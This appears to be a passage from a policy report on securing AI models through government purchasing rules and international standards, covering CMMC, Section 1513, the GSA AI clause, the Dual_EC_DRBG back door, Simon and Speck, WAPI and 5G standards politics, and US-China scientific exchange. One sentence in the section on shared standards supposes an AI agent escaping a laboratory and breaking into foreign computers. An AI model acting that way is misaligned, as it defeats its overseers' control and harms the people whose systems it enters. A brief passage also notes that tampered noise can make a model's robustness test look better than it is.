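The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. An agency that uses its own standard must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, provides the details for both regulation and purchasing. Under the circular, a voluntary consensus body has open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus.

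In 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed forces to prefer commercial specifications to military ones. Military specifications had made ordinary goods expensive and kept commercial companies from selling to the military. An agency that uses a common standard can buy what companies already sell, without paying its own staff to write a specification.

The Act does not require an agency to use a standard when it does not need one, and a standard can count as impractical if it does not meet the agency's needs. The Army could therefore ask the helicopter company for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, or decide that the standard was too weak.

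In security, agencies have mostly relied on the government's own documents. Level 2 of CMMC uses 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171, which NIST wrote with public comment but without a vote in a consensus body. Agencies likely didn't rely on ISO/IEC 27001 because it lets each company choose its controls, while a buyer with thousands of suppliers wants to check them all against the same list. The 1995 Act has therefore mattered less for AI security than its wording suggests.

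### Section 1513 and the AI that the Pentagon buys

Congress applied this method to AI in section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft. It should draw on NIST's security publications as far as possible and extend existing programmes such as CMMC. The department must then change its purchasing rules to require contractors to follow the framework.

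The law also calls for protection proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. It gives priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers that handle intelligence and military command. This approach is closer to RAND's security levels than to a management standard.

Section 1513 covers a model's weights, source code, training data and development methods, as well as the finished product. But it applies only to companies that have a contract or other agreement with the department. The helicopter software company has such an agreement, but the developer that supplies its language model may not. On a literal reading, the section would then not cover that developer, even though it holds the original weights. The Pentagon could fix this by making contractors pass the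 requirements down to their suppliers, as they do under CMMC.

Another problem is that a developer could keep one copy of a model on a heavily guarded government server and another on the ordinary servers that its commercial customers use. A thief would go for the second copy and get the same model. The section's definition of covered technology seems broad enough to include every copy of the weights, but the section also says that requirements should be "narrowly tailored". If the Pentagon's lawyers apply the rule only to the government's copy, it will do very little against theft.

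Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that the section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. By late November, the department had apparently not published a framework or a draft contract rule. Its smaller steps include an instruction that took effect in September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction lets teams writing proprietary software use only AI tools that meet the department's AI cybersecurity guide and have formal approval. This protects the Pentagon's own code and data, but the instruction does not cover how a developer should guard a model. Meanwhile, the department suspended much of the programme that Congress had told it to build on.

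### The record of CMMC

The Pentagon introduced CMMC in 2020 because it wanted outside assessors to check its contractors' security. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) recounts the delays that followed. The Biden administration reviewed the programme in 2021 and cut it from five levels to three. Rule-making lasted until 2025, and the first phase, which relied mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. The second phase, due a year later, would have made outside certification a general requirement, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026.

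| Level | Information it protects | Security requirements | Check planned for the second phase | Check during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessor every three years for many contracts | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors every three years | None at this level |

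The security requirements for Levels 1 and 2 did not change, and the Department of War still conducts some assessments itself. Contractors that promise to protect sensitive information have to do so, but usually no independent assessor will check that they do.

The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) gives the official reasons for the changes. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that the costs were driving small companies away and that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline. Michael Duffey, who oversees acquisition, said purchasing had to be on a "wartime footing". Duffey put the average cost of Level 2 at about $150,000 per contractor, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*.

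That sum matters far more to a small company. A company with defence sales of $1 million a year and a 10 per cent profit margin would earn $300,000 over the three years between assessments, so $150,000 would be half of its profit. For a company with sales of $100 million and the same margin, it would be 0.5 per cent. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told Congress he had been quoted just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee.

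His quote included preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee. Contractors had a duty to meet the 110 requirements, so part of the cost is for security they should already have had, and suspending the outside assessments does not remove that cost. The small companies had a better complaint about scope. Officials often mark information as sensitive without good reason or mark it unclearly, and suppliers then have to secure whole sets of documents to protect a few. More accurate marking would reduce costs without lowering the standard. An AI framework will need the same care in deciding which models require strict protection.

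The reliability of self-assessments is harder to judge. Jacob Hill of Summit Seven, a company that helps contractors comply, told GovCIO Media & Research that government assessors have found contractors scoring 100 or 150 points lower than they had reported. He has a commercial interest, and the government may inspect the companies it already suspects, so the typical gap could be smaller. Still, his account fits the results of the Gujarat experiment, and a contractor that assesses itself is under even less scrutiny than a plant that hires its own auditor.

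Davies also objects, reasonably, that outside certification shows a company's security only at one moment. Leslie Beavers, a former senior official, suggested to GovCIO Media & Research that the government combine self-assessments with scans of contractors' public-facing systems. The scans would be cheap and could run continuously. They could find an unpatched web server, but not an employee with unnecessary access to model weights.

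The suspension has had a smaller effect than might be expected. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey of defence contractors in which 78.2 per cent were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2. Only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon, were relaxing the second-phase requirements for their subcontractors. But the survey came from Redspin, which sells assessments, and contractors that value certification may have been more likely to answer. The 78.2 per cent figure also combines companies that have a certificate with those that only intend to get one, so it does not measure uptake.

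The review was meant to take 60 days. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from their requirements. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. The pause was still in force when the small contractors testified on 18 November.

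CMMC's history shows that a purchasing rule can make thousands of companies document their security and spend money on it. Nobody has published good evidence on whether certified contractors suffer fewer thefts, and the suspension makes it less likely that there will soon be enough certified companies to compare.

### Rules for buying AI and cloud services

Civilian agencies have moved faster. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, issued a contract clause for language models on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when the government buys a language model and puts government data into it or gets government data out of it.

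Under the clause, a contractor must report an incident affecting those data within 72 hours and give 30 days' notice before replacing the model. It may not use the data to train models for other customers without permission. When the contract ends, it must delete the data and any weights it has adjusted for the government. It must also pass certain duties to subcontractors that handle the data in particular kinds of AI work. The clause defines these kinds of work by an appendix to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so part of a voluntary document helps determine who has a binding duty.

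A contractor that builds on another company's model may not control that model. If the developer discovers an intrusion and doesn't tell the contractor for a week, the contractor may not know that it has anything to report. The clause therefore gives contractors a reason to demand prompt notice from developers, though a small contractor may have little power to get it.

Subcontractors can use material from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, to show that they can protect the data. Providers seeking authorisation have traditionally had to implement a set of low, moderate or high-level controls from NIST's catalogue and have an independent assessor test them. The programme has been moving towards more automated checks since 2025. A 2022 law requires agencies to presume that an authorised service's security assessment is adequate for their own use, which resembles the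 EU's presumption of conformity but operates between agencies. One assessment can then serve many buyers, so providers can justify the cost more easily. An authorisation, like an ISO certificate, may not cover the computers used to train new models.

An agency can also set requirements that have little to do with security. In December 2025, OMB told agencies to require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and the Pentagon issued contract templates for this requirement in October 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect output. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. No consensus standard defines ideological neutrality,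 so officials have to judge it from the vendor's documents and the model's answers, which is much harder for a company to prepare for than a published test.

WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the same defence act calls for intelligence agencies to have their own AI testing standards and model contract terms.

### NATO agreements and a standard for buyers

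Allied armed forces face the coordination problem that network standards solve. If each country buys drones that only its own equipment can control, their forces cannot easily operate together. NATO members address this through standardisation agreements (STANAGs), which commit governments to implementing a common standard. STANAG 4586, for example, covers the links between drones and their control stations.

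Each NATO member decides whether to ratify an agreement, and it may attach reservations. If it ratifies, it has to carry out the agreement through its own orders and contracts. A drone manufacturer has no duty under STANAG 4586 until a defence ministry writes the standard into a purchase contract. NATO cannot fine a government that ratifies an agreement and then buys something else, although that government's forces will suffer from the incompatibility.

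That incentive is much weaker for AI security, because allies cannot easily see how well a partner's models are guarded. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and its Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard in 2023. Members would still have to put such a standard into their contracts and check that suppliers meet it.

IEEE 3119, published in 2025, sets out how a public body buying AI should define its problem, evaluate vendors and their products, negotiate the contract and monitor the system afterwards. A city council that has never bought AI could use it to decide what evidence to ask for, rather than leaving that decision to the vendor. The standard does not specify a level of security, so a buyer could follow every step and still ask for too little security.

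### Where the buyer's power runs out

Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon to influence AI security standards in the general market because it buys so much. This is plausible for companies that depend on defence contracts, but less so for the developers of the most advanced models. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's revenue was then running at about $10 billion a year, so even if it had received the full $200 million in one year, that would have been only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

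A developer will accept a security requirement if its profit on the contract would exceed the cost of meeting the requirement. A developer that expected to make a $40 million profit on a $200 million contract would spend $5 million on better access logs, but it would not spend $300 million on isolated networks for that contract alone. Government purchasing can therefore get developers to make moderate improvements, but protection against the most capable states probably needs direct subsidies, a law or a developer that wants the protection anyway.

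A large developer can refuse the Pentagon's contract terms, as Anthropic has already done. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of deals after the company refused to allow unrestricted use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. Such a label can hurt a company more than losing a contract, because it can stop other defence suppliers from using the company's products in their work for the Pentagon. The dispute was about how the military could use the models, and developers have much less reason to resist a requirement to protect their own weights.

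Military urgency also works against strict requirements. Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026) quotes a September memo stating that the department "must buy faster, simpler, and more competitively". Section 1513 directs the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI down. This is sensible in principle, since a requirement that delays a useful defence by two years may do more harm than good. But in a crisis officials can see the harm from delay immediately, while a theft may stay hidden for years, so they will probably give security too little weight. The CMMC suspension happened without a crisis, which suggests the pressure would be greater during one.

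Buyers have the least influence over the security of models that a laboratory uses only internally. Section 1513 covers AI that the Pentagon has acquired, and GSA's clause excludes certain internal systems that the contractor does not deliver to the government. Neither rule would directly protect the weights of a much more capable model that a developer kept in its research department. That model may share staff, login systems and networks with the one on sale, so stricter security for the one on sale could help protect both. A developer that builds a separate environment for government work removes most of that benefit.

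For unreleased models, the American government has relied mainly on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse through which developers can volunteer to have the Pentagon scan their systems for vulnerabilities before release. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the companies had agreed that a 30-day examination was a good idea. However, a check just before release takes place after the model has already been available inside the laboratory.

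### Purchasing compared with legal recognition

| | Purchasing | Legal recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Three weeks from issue to effect for GSA's clause, almost six years from launch to first contracts for CMMC | About three and a half years from the first request to the first cited standard for the EU's AI Act |
| Reach | Government suppliers and their subcontractors, including for military systems | All companies that the law covers, whether or not they sell to the government |
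| Reversal | A memo suspended CMMC's second phase in one day | The EU needed a new regulation to postpone its high-risk duties |

How quickly a purchasing rule takes effect depends mostly on how the buyer checks compliance. GSA could act quickly because its clause uses notices, written assurances and existing certificates. CMMC needed a new profession of assessors, large enough for the whole defence industry, and rules for accrediting them. A rule that made developers prove their model weights could withstand an attack by a state would need assessors with even rarer skills, so it would probably be slow too.

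Contract rules are easy to reverse because officials can often change them without new legislation. National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026) explains that program offices had to remove the suspended requirements from open tenders as soon as practicable and from existing contracts at the next suitable modification. The Pentagon can also use a class deviation, which lets it depart from the normal purchasing rules for a whole category of contracts. Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) records that it used one to introduce new rules on information and supply-chain security. This flexibility is useful when a requirement is badly designed, but a company may hesitate to spend heavily on security if the next memo could make the investment unnecessary.

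Section 1513 combines the two routes. Congress required the framework by law, so the Pentagon cannot cancel it by memo, the way it suspended CMMC's second phase. But Congress let the Pentagon decide the date, the details and much of the balance between security and speed, so the Pentagon can comply slowly and require little.

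## How covert influence and rivalry can turn standards against security

When a government makes its suppliers follow a standard, it also spreads any weakness the standard contains. The US government requires certain cryptographic devices to use a random-number generator that NIST has approved, and *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) points out that a few designs have become ubiquitous as a result. From 2006 to 2013, the approved designs included one from the National Security Agency (NSA), which could probably predict its output.

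### The back door in Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker cannot guess. A computer collects a little true randomness, and a generator uses it to produce a long stream of random-looking numbers. Some become secret keys, and others are sent openly over the network. An attacker who can work out the secret numbers from the open ones can read the encrypted traffic.

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Such a curve has a rule for adding points, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. Multiplying is quick, but working back from the result to the number is practically impossible. At each step, the generator uses a secret number *s* to calculate *sQ* and outputs most of that point's first coordinate. It then calculates *sP* and keeps that point's first coordinate as its next secret number.

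Suppose the designer knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. After seeing one output, the designer can reconstruct *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

The first coordinate of *sP* is the next secret number, so the designer can predict everything that follows. The generator holds back 16 bits of each coordinate, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Nobody can find *d* from *P* and *Q* alone, so the back door is useless to anyone who did not help choose the points.

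It therefore matters who chose *Q* and how. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an email exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where *Q* came from. Johnson answered that it was essentially the public key for some random private key. Anyone who had kept that private key could calculate *d*. A more transparent method was available, but Johnson wrote that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

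ISO published a standard that included Dual EC in 2005, before NIST published its own in June 2006. SC 27's 2003 draft on random-number generation had not included Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved that draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* notes that none of the documents named Dual EC's author, so the committees may not have known that it came from the NSA. The American proposal probably succeeded because it was long, detailed and ready to use, and few national delegations had anyone who could analyse it.

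Outside cryptographers soon found faults. In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway showed that the output was measurably biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved his attack in May. Making the generator output fewer bits at each step would have reduced the bias and closed the back door, but NIST published the standard unchanged. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained at a conference how whoever chose the points could predict the output. NIST told a critic it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

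Two employees of the company Certicom had discovered the back door much earlier, by January 2005, and applied for patents on both exploiting and avoiding it. According to Project Bullrun, the NSA learned of it by 2005. Anyone could read the patent application from July 2006, but an open process helps only if somebody reads the documents and has the power to act on them.

Newspapers reported in September 2013 that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm the back door. NIST then advised everyone to stop using Dual EC. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) quotes the NSA's director of research, who in 2015 called the agency's failure to drop its support for Dual EC after 2007 "regrettable". That remark is not an admission of a back door, and no public document shows that the NSA kept *d*. But the agency's refusal to allow a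 transparent *Q* is hard to explain if it did not.

It is less clear how much Dual EC was used. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in a popular software library, and dozens of other commercial libraries offered it. But *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) concludes that its use appears to have been rare in practice. Dual EC could be widely available but rarely used because most programmers with a choice would have avoided such a slow generator.

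Juniper Networks used Dual EC in equipment for private networks but chose its own *Q*. In December 2015 Juniper announced that an intruder had altered its source code and replaced *Q* with another point, which let the intruder decrypt traffic for up to three years. The intruder did not need the NSA's secret number, because the design already allowed a back door and changing one constant was enough to take it over.

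### What NIST changed

According to Kelsey's *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), NIST relied on the NSA for knowledge of elliptic curves that its own staff lacked. The small group that edited the standard ignored or played down outside criticism, and one of its members championed Dual EC. Kelsey also wrote that NIST's records were so poor that it had trouble reconstructing what had happened.

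NIST asked its advisory committee, VCAT, for a review. VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, make greater use of open competitions, and always be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when warranted. NIST removed Dual EC from its standard and promised to name every co-author, identify NSA contributions and answer public comments publicly. NIST says it adopted the revised procedures in March 2016.

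Kelsey thought these changes might help but were mostly "not enough" to stop another Dual EC. He put more hope in independent expertise and in staff who expect serious attackers to target standards. His view is convincing because he had already asked the right question in 2004 but did not see why the answer mattered. Better records would have helped the later investigation more than they would have helped him then.

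No AI standard has a publicly known back door, but AI standards could contain unexplained numbers, such as the seed that selects test questions or the pass mark of a robustness test. AI systems also use random numbers directly. One method checks a model's robustness by adding random noise to an input many times and seeing whether the answer changes. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) shows that an attacker who tampers with this noise can make a model seem more robust than it is, and that the tests NIST suggests for random numbers did not detect the tampering. A committee can reduce the danger by deriving its constants through a public procedure, or by combining random numbers from several members so that none of them controls the result.

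### Why ISO's experts rejected Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published two more ciphers, Simon and Speck, designed for devices with very little computing power, such as small sensors. In 2014 it began trying to get SC 27 to add them to an existing ISO/IEC standard. This time the designers were publicly known. Two of them became editors of the project, which made them responsible for answering objections to their own work.

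Delegates asked for a design rationale, an explanation of the designers' choices and which attacks they had tried. The NSA refused for years, then supplied one in 2017 that mostly cited other people's published research. One dispute was over the number of rounds, the repeated steps in which a cipher scrambles data. The security margin is the share of rounds beyond those that known attacks can break. The designers claimed an average margin of about 30 per cent, but delegates combined the designers' own statements and found that no version of Speck had more than about 18 per cent.

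The designers also would not say whether the NSA knew of unpublished attacks. Reuters' *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* reported that more than a dozen of the experts involved feared the agency could break the ciphers. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters that he did not trust the designers. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who had warned against Dual EC in 2007, agreed with him in *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (2017).

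At this stage, a draft generally needs two thirds of the votes for and against.

| Ballot before the meeting in | For | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

The committee's leaders could have treated the October result of just over two thirds as consensus, but they did not, because serious technical objections remained. In April 2018, even after the NSA had offered to drop the smaller versions of the ciphers, eight of the 16 countries at the meeting voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

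The NSA had a fair argument too. According to a page from East Carolina University, Neal Ziring, an NSA technical director, said that academics around the world had analysed both ciphers and that the ciphers had "solid security". Nobody has publicly broken the full versions. The working group stated that the cancellation was not a judgement on the ciphers' security, so it may have rejected sound work. Most of the detail about the meetings comes from delegates who opposed the ciphers and may remember the NSA's conduct unfavourably.

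Even so, the process mostly worked. Users of a cipher cannot see a hidden weakness, so the designers should have to explain their choices, and the NSA had little to lose by doing so if it had nothing to hide. When alternatives exist, rejecting a good cipher is also a smaller mistake than approving a bad one. NIST later ran an open competition for such ciphers, chose a European design called Ascon in 2023 and published the final standard in 2025.

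The episode also shows how much Dual EC damaged trust in American proposals. The doubters included delegates from allied countries, and the Belgian delegate Tomer Ashur said the Russians and Chinese were more cooperative in addressing concerns.

NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* records that ISO still published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags in November 2018, only months after SC 27 had cancelled its project. The standards came from SC 31, a subcommittee for automatic identification, and the Simon standard remained in force after a review in April 2024, according to an ISO/IEC catalogue entry. A proposal that fails before specialists can therefore succeed in a committee with different interests. This is a practical concern for AI security, which falls between SC 27 and SC 42.

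### WAPI and the cost of a national standard

China's wireless security standard, WAPI, shows how a reasonable security concern can become a trade dispute. Early Wi-Fi encryption was badly flawed, and in 2003 China issued a replacement and planned to make it compulsory for wireless equipment sold in the country. Its encryption algorithm was secret. Foreign companies had to get it through selected Chinese companies, some of them competitors, and might have had to reveal their own product designs.

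American chip companies objected, and their government took up the complaint. In April 2004 China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. The IEEE finished its own improved Wi-Fi security that year, and both it and WAPI went to ISO for approval. China published WAPI's algorithm in early 2006, but ISO's national bodies approved the IEEE's system in March and rejected WAPI. Chinese officials complained that the process had been unfair.

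WAPI survived in China, and phone makers later built it into handsets for the Chinese market alongside ordinary Wi-Fi security. Supporting both systems costs money and gives engineers more code to get wrong. WAPI's algorithm was also secret while China was trying to make the standard compulsory, so outside cryptographers could not test it and foreign users could not rule out a back door.

### Patents and voting blocs in 5G

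Mobile networks had split in a similar way. In 2009 the Chinese government licensed each of its three mobile operators to use a different 3G technology, one of them developed in China. For 5G, the world's main companies wrote one set of specifications through the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a partnership of regional and national standards organisations, including one from China.

The companies then fought over whose inventions went into the common standard. If a phone cannot follow the standard without using a company's patent, the phone's maker has to pay that company. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, announced in 2021 that it would charge up to $2.50 per 5G phone. A manufacturer that sells 100 million of these phones could owe Huawei $250 million, even if Huawei's invention is no more secure than the alternative.

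In 2016, 3GPP had to choose methods for correcting transmission errors. Huawei favoured one called polar codes, while Qualcomm and other companies favoured LDPC. The Chinese company Lenovo supported LDPC in one round and polar codes in a later one. The final compromise used LDPC for data and polar codes for the signals that control the connection. When Lenovo's vote for LDPC became widely known in China in 2018, internet users accused the company of being unpatriotic, and its founder publicly defended it.

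The advocacy group Encode reports that information emerged in 2021 indicating that all Chinese representatives in telecoms standards meetings had been told to back Huawei's proposal. Lenovo's first vote shows that Chinese companies did not always act together, but the public reaction would make the next company hesitate to vote independently. Still, Huawei got only part of what it wanted in 2016, despite broad Chinese support in the final round.

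The 5G equipment market split despite having a common standard. Australia effectively barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, and in 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Both governments were mainly concerned about Huawei itself and the Chinese government. A specification that defines how a base station encrypts a call does not guarantee that the manufacturer will never send a malicious software update. An AI standard would have the same limitation if customers did not trust the company running the model.

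### Do more delegates mean more control?

Encode counts 19 Chinese leadership positions in 3GPP, compared with 14 for the EU and 12 for the United States. It also reports that Chinese companies submitted 830 technical documents on wired communications in 2019, more than the next three countries combined. These figures cover telecommunications, and the pattern is different in AI committees.

Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence*, found that 37 per cent of participants' affiliations in the IEEE's AI standards work were with organisations in the United States and 18 per cent with Chinese ones. The IEEE committee's chair worked for a Chinese company, and its vice-chair and secretary were American. In May 2023 Americans chaired both SC 42 and its parent committee, and the Chinese-led working group in SC 42 had ended. Chinese authors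 wrote 10 per cent of the studies by the ITU's AI focus groups between 2018 and 2023, while the EU and Britain contributed the most. These groups do preparatory work for standards but have no mandate to write them. The figures are two or three years old, so the balance may have changed.

China has one vote in SC 42, however many experts it sends. Suppose 40 countries vote on an enquiry draft, which fails if more than a quarter of them vote against it. China would need ten partners to block the draft and at least 29 to pass it. A bloc therefore needs far fewer votes to stop a standard than to pass one, as the eight countries that resisted Simon and Speck found.

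An IEEE ballot generally needs 75 per cent approval. If the voters had the same affiliations as the committee's participants and those from each country voted together, the Americans could block a draft alone, but the Chinese could not. In 3GPP each member company can vote, and a proposal needs 71 per cent if the members cannot reach consensus. A country whose many member companies vote together therefore has more power there than in ISO. At the ITU, where governments decide, China could gain more from diplomatic alliances than from sending extra engineers.

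Leadership positions bring influence that vote counts don't capture. A chair can decide how long to discuss an objection and whether there is consensus. A large number of proposals can also wear people down. If each of those 830 documents took five hours to review, one engineer would need about two and a half years to review them all. Encode reports that Chinese subsidies encourage poor submissions and that some American companies have left standards bodies in frustration. Their departure makes the problem worse because they can no longer improve or block drafts.

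The data therefore show something weaker than control. Huawei's proposal for a new internet protocol, which would reportedly have let governments cut off individual users, failed at the ITU despite support from other authoritarian states. Dual EC is a better example of control, and it required only one well-prepared national delegation and other participants who did not check the delegation's work.

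### How export controls emptied seats

American policy once made that checking harder for American engineers. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and dozens of its affiliates on the Entity List, which means companies need a licence to send them goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. "Technology" includes technical know-how, so an engineer who explained an unpublished design in front of a Huawei employee might be exporting it.

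Published information is exempt, but companies could not be sure that a draft discussed in a members-only meeting counted as published. A mistake could bring heavy penalties, so some companies told their engineers to keep quiet or stay away. The restrictions covered what Americans told Huawei, so Huawei's engineers could keep making proposals. The IEEE briefly barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed the decision after the department clarified the rules.

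The US Commerce Department issued a temporary licence for work with Huawei on 5G standards. Kerry (2024) argues in *Small Yards, Big Tents* that the licence backfired by implying that export controls applied to participation in international standards bodies generally, which hurt American participation more than it hurt Huawei.

The department solved the problem in stages. In June 2020 it let companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. This exemption did not cover meetings with other listed companies, which by then included the Chinese AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. In September 2022 the department extended the exemption to everyone on the Entity List, and to software and some encryption technology. A final rule in July 2024 kept the exemption, clarified what counts as standards work and set no expiry date.

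An American engineer can now discuss most of a draft AI standard with a SenseTime employee without a licence. The engineer still needs one to share more tightly controlled technology, such as some advanced chip designs, or to share restricted technology for a separate business project. The exemption is meant for standards that the participants intend to publish, so it might not cover a confidential document on protecting model weights.

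### Shared standards or allied ones

Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, thinks China should stay in the international bodies. Western governments spent years urging China to join them instead of imposing national standards such as WAPI, so it would be odd to panic now that it has. People who work on standards told him that Chinese delegates often contribute constructively and that weak proposals usually fail. He also cites a study by Matt Sheehan that found most industry commenters did not believe China was breaking or manipulating the rules. An American telecommunications advisory committee found no evidence that governments had "comprehensively co-opted" the process.

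This evidence comes largely from companies and engineers who must keep working with Chinese colleagues and customers. "Comprehensively" is also a demanding test, since a government could influence one important clause without taking over the whole process. Kerry accepts that the Chinese state's power over its companies is a reason for concern, and he proposes protecting the standards bodies' procedures and limiting direct government leadership to narrow security needs.

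Proposals for allied standards differ in how far they go. Encode wants more money for NIST and closer international coordination, because it fears that Chinese standards could spread surveillance and weak privacy protection. Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine went further in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, proposing that twelve technologically advanced democracies form a group to coordinate technology policy, including standards. Few people argue that the United States should leave ISO altogether. In practice, allies have mostly compared positions before meeting everyone else, for example through a standards network set up by Australia, India, Japan and the United States. NATO's standards agreements are limited to allies, but they serve armed forces that plan to fight together.

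For AI, a shared body makes most sense for terms, test methods and the protocols that agents use to identify themselves. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country can break into computers in another, and investigators can trace it more easily if both countries record agents' identities in the same way. Chinese developers are also more likely to follow a standard that Chinese engineers helped write. If each side wrote its own standards, a company selling in both markets would have to maintain two systems, as phone makers did with WAPI.

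Protecting model weights against a rival state is harder. If engineers explain in a shared committee which defences a foreign intelligence service could get past, they may be telling that service where to attack. A group limited to allies could discuss this more freely and would probably agree sooner. But it could defer to its most powerful member, as NIST did to the NSA, and secrecy would keep out independent experts like the cryptographers who found the problems with Dual EC.

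Cryptographers have long held that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the keys stay secret. An allied group could apply this principle by publishing its requirements so that outside experts can try to break them, and keeping secret only the keys, the layout of particular sites and any unfixed weaknesses.

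## How scientists of rival states exchange knowledge

Nuclear scientists had to decide what to share with a rival and what to keep secret long before AI developers did. American and Soviet researchers met regularly from the late 1950s, and in the 1990s American and Russian researchers worked inside each other's weapons laboratories. These exchanges are probably the best evidence on what rivals can safely teach each other, although an AI model is much easier to copy than a warhead.

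### What they exchange and how

A concept, such as the idea of putting a lock on a nuclear weapon, is the simplest thing to pass on. A published method contains enough detail for a stranger to repeat the work. A test result describes what a system did under particular conditions and means little to anyone who doesn't know them. People learn hands-on know-how, which sociologists call tacit knowledge, by working beside someone who already has the skill. A paper may explain how to train a model, but a team that tries it may need months, or help from someone who has done it before, to find settings that work.

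Scientists share concepts and methods through journals and conferences. American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). China has also been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Scientists need longer contact to pass on know-how, such as in a shared workplace. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks.

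Governments learn from these contacts mainly by talking to the people involved. Participants in a Track II dialogue do not represent their governments, but many are former officials or advise current ones. They can try out an idea and tell their government how the other side reacted, and the government can deny having proposed it.

### How much credit Pugwash deserves

The best-known Track II dialogue began with a 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He doesn't test this claim, and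 he co-founded the institute that hosted a similar meeting on AI.

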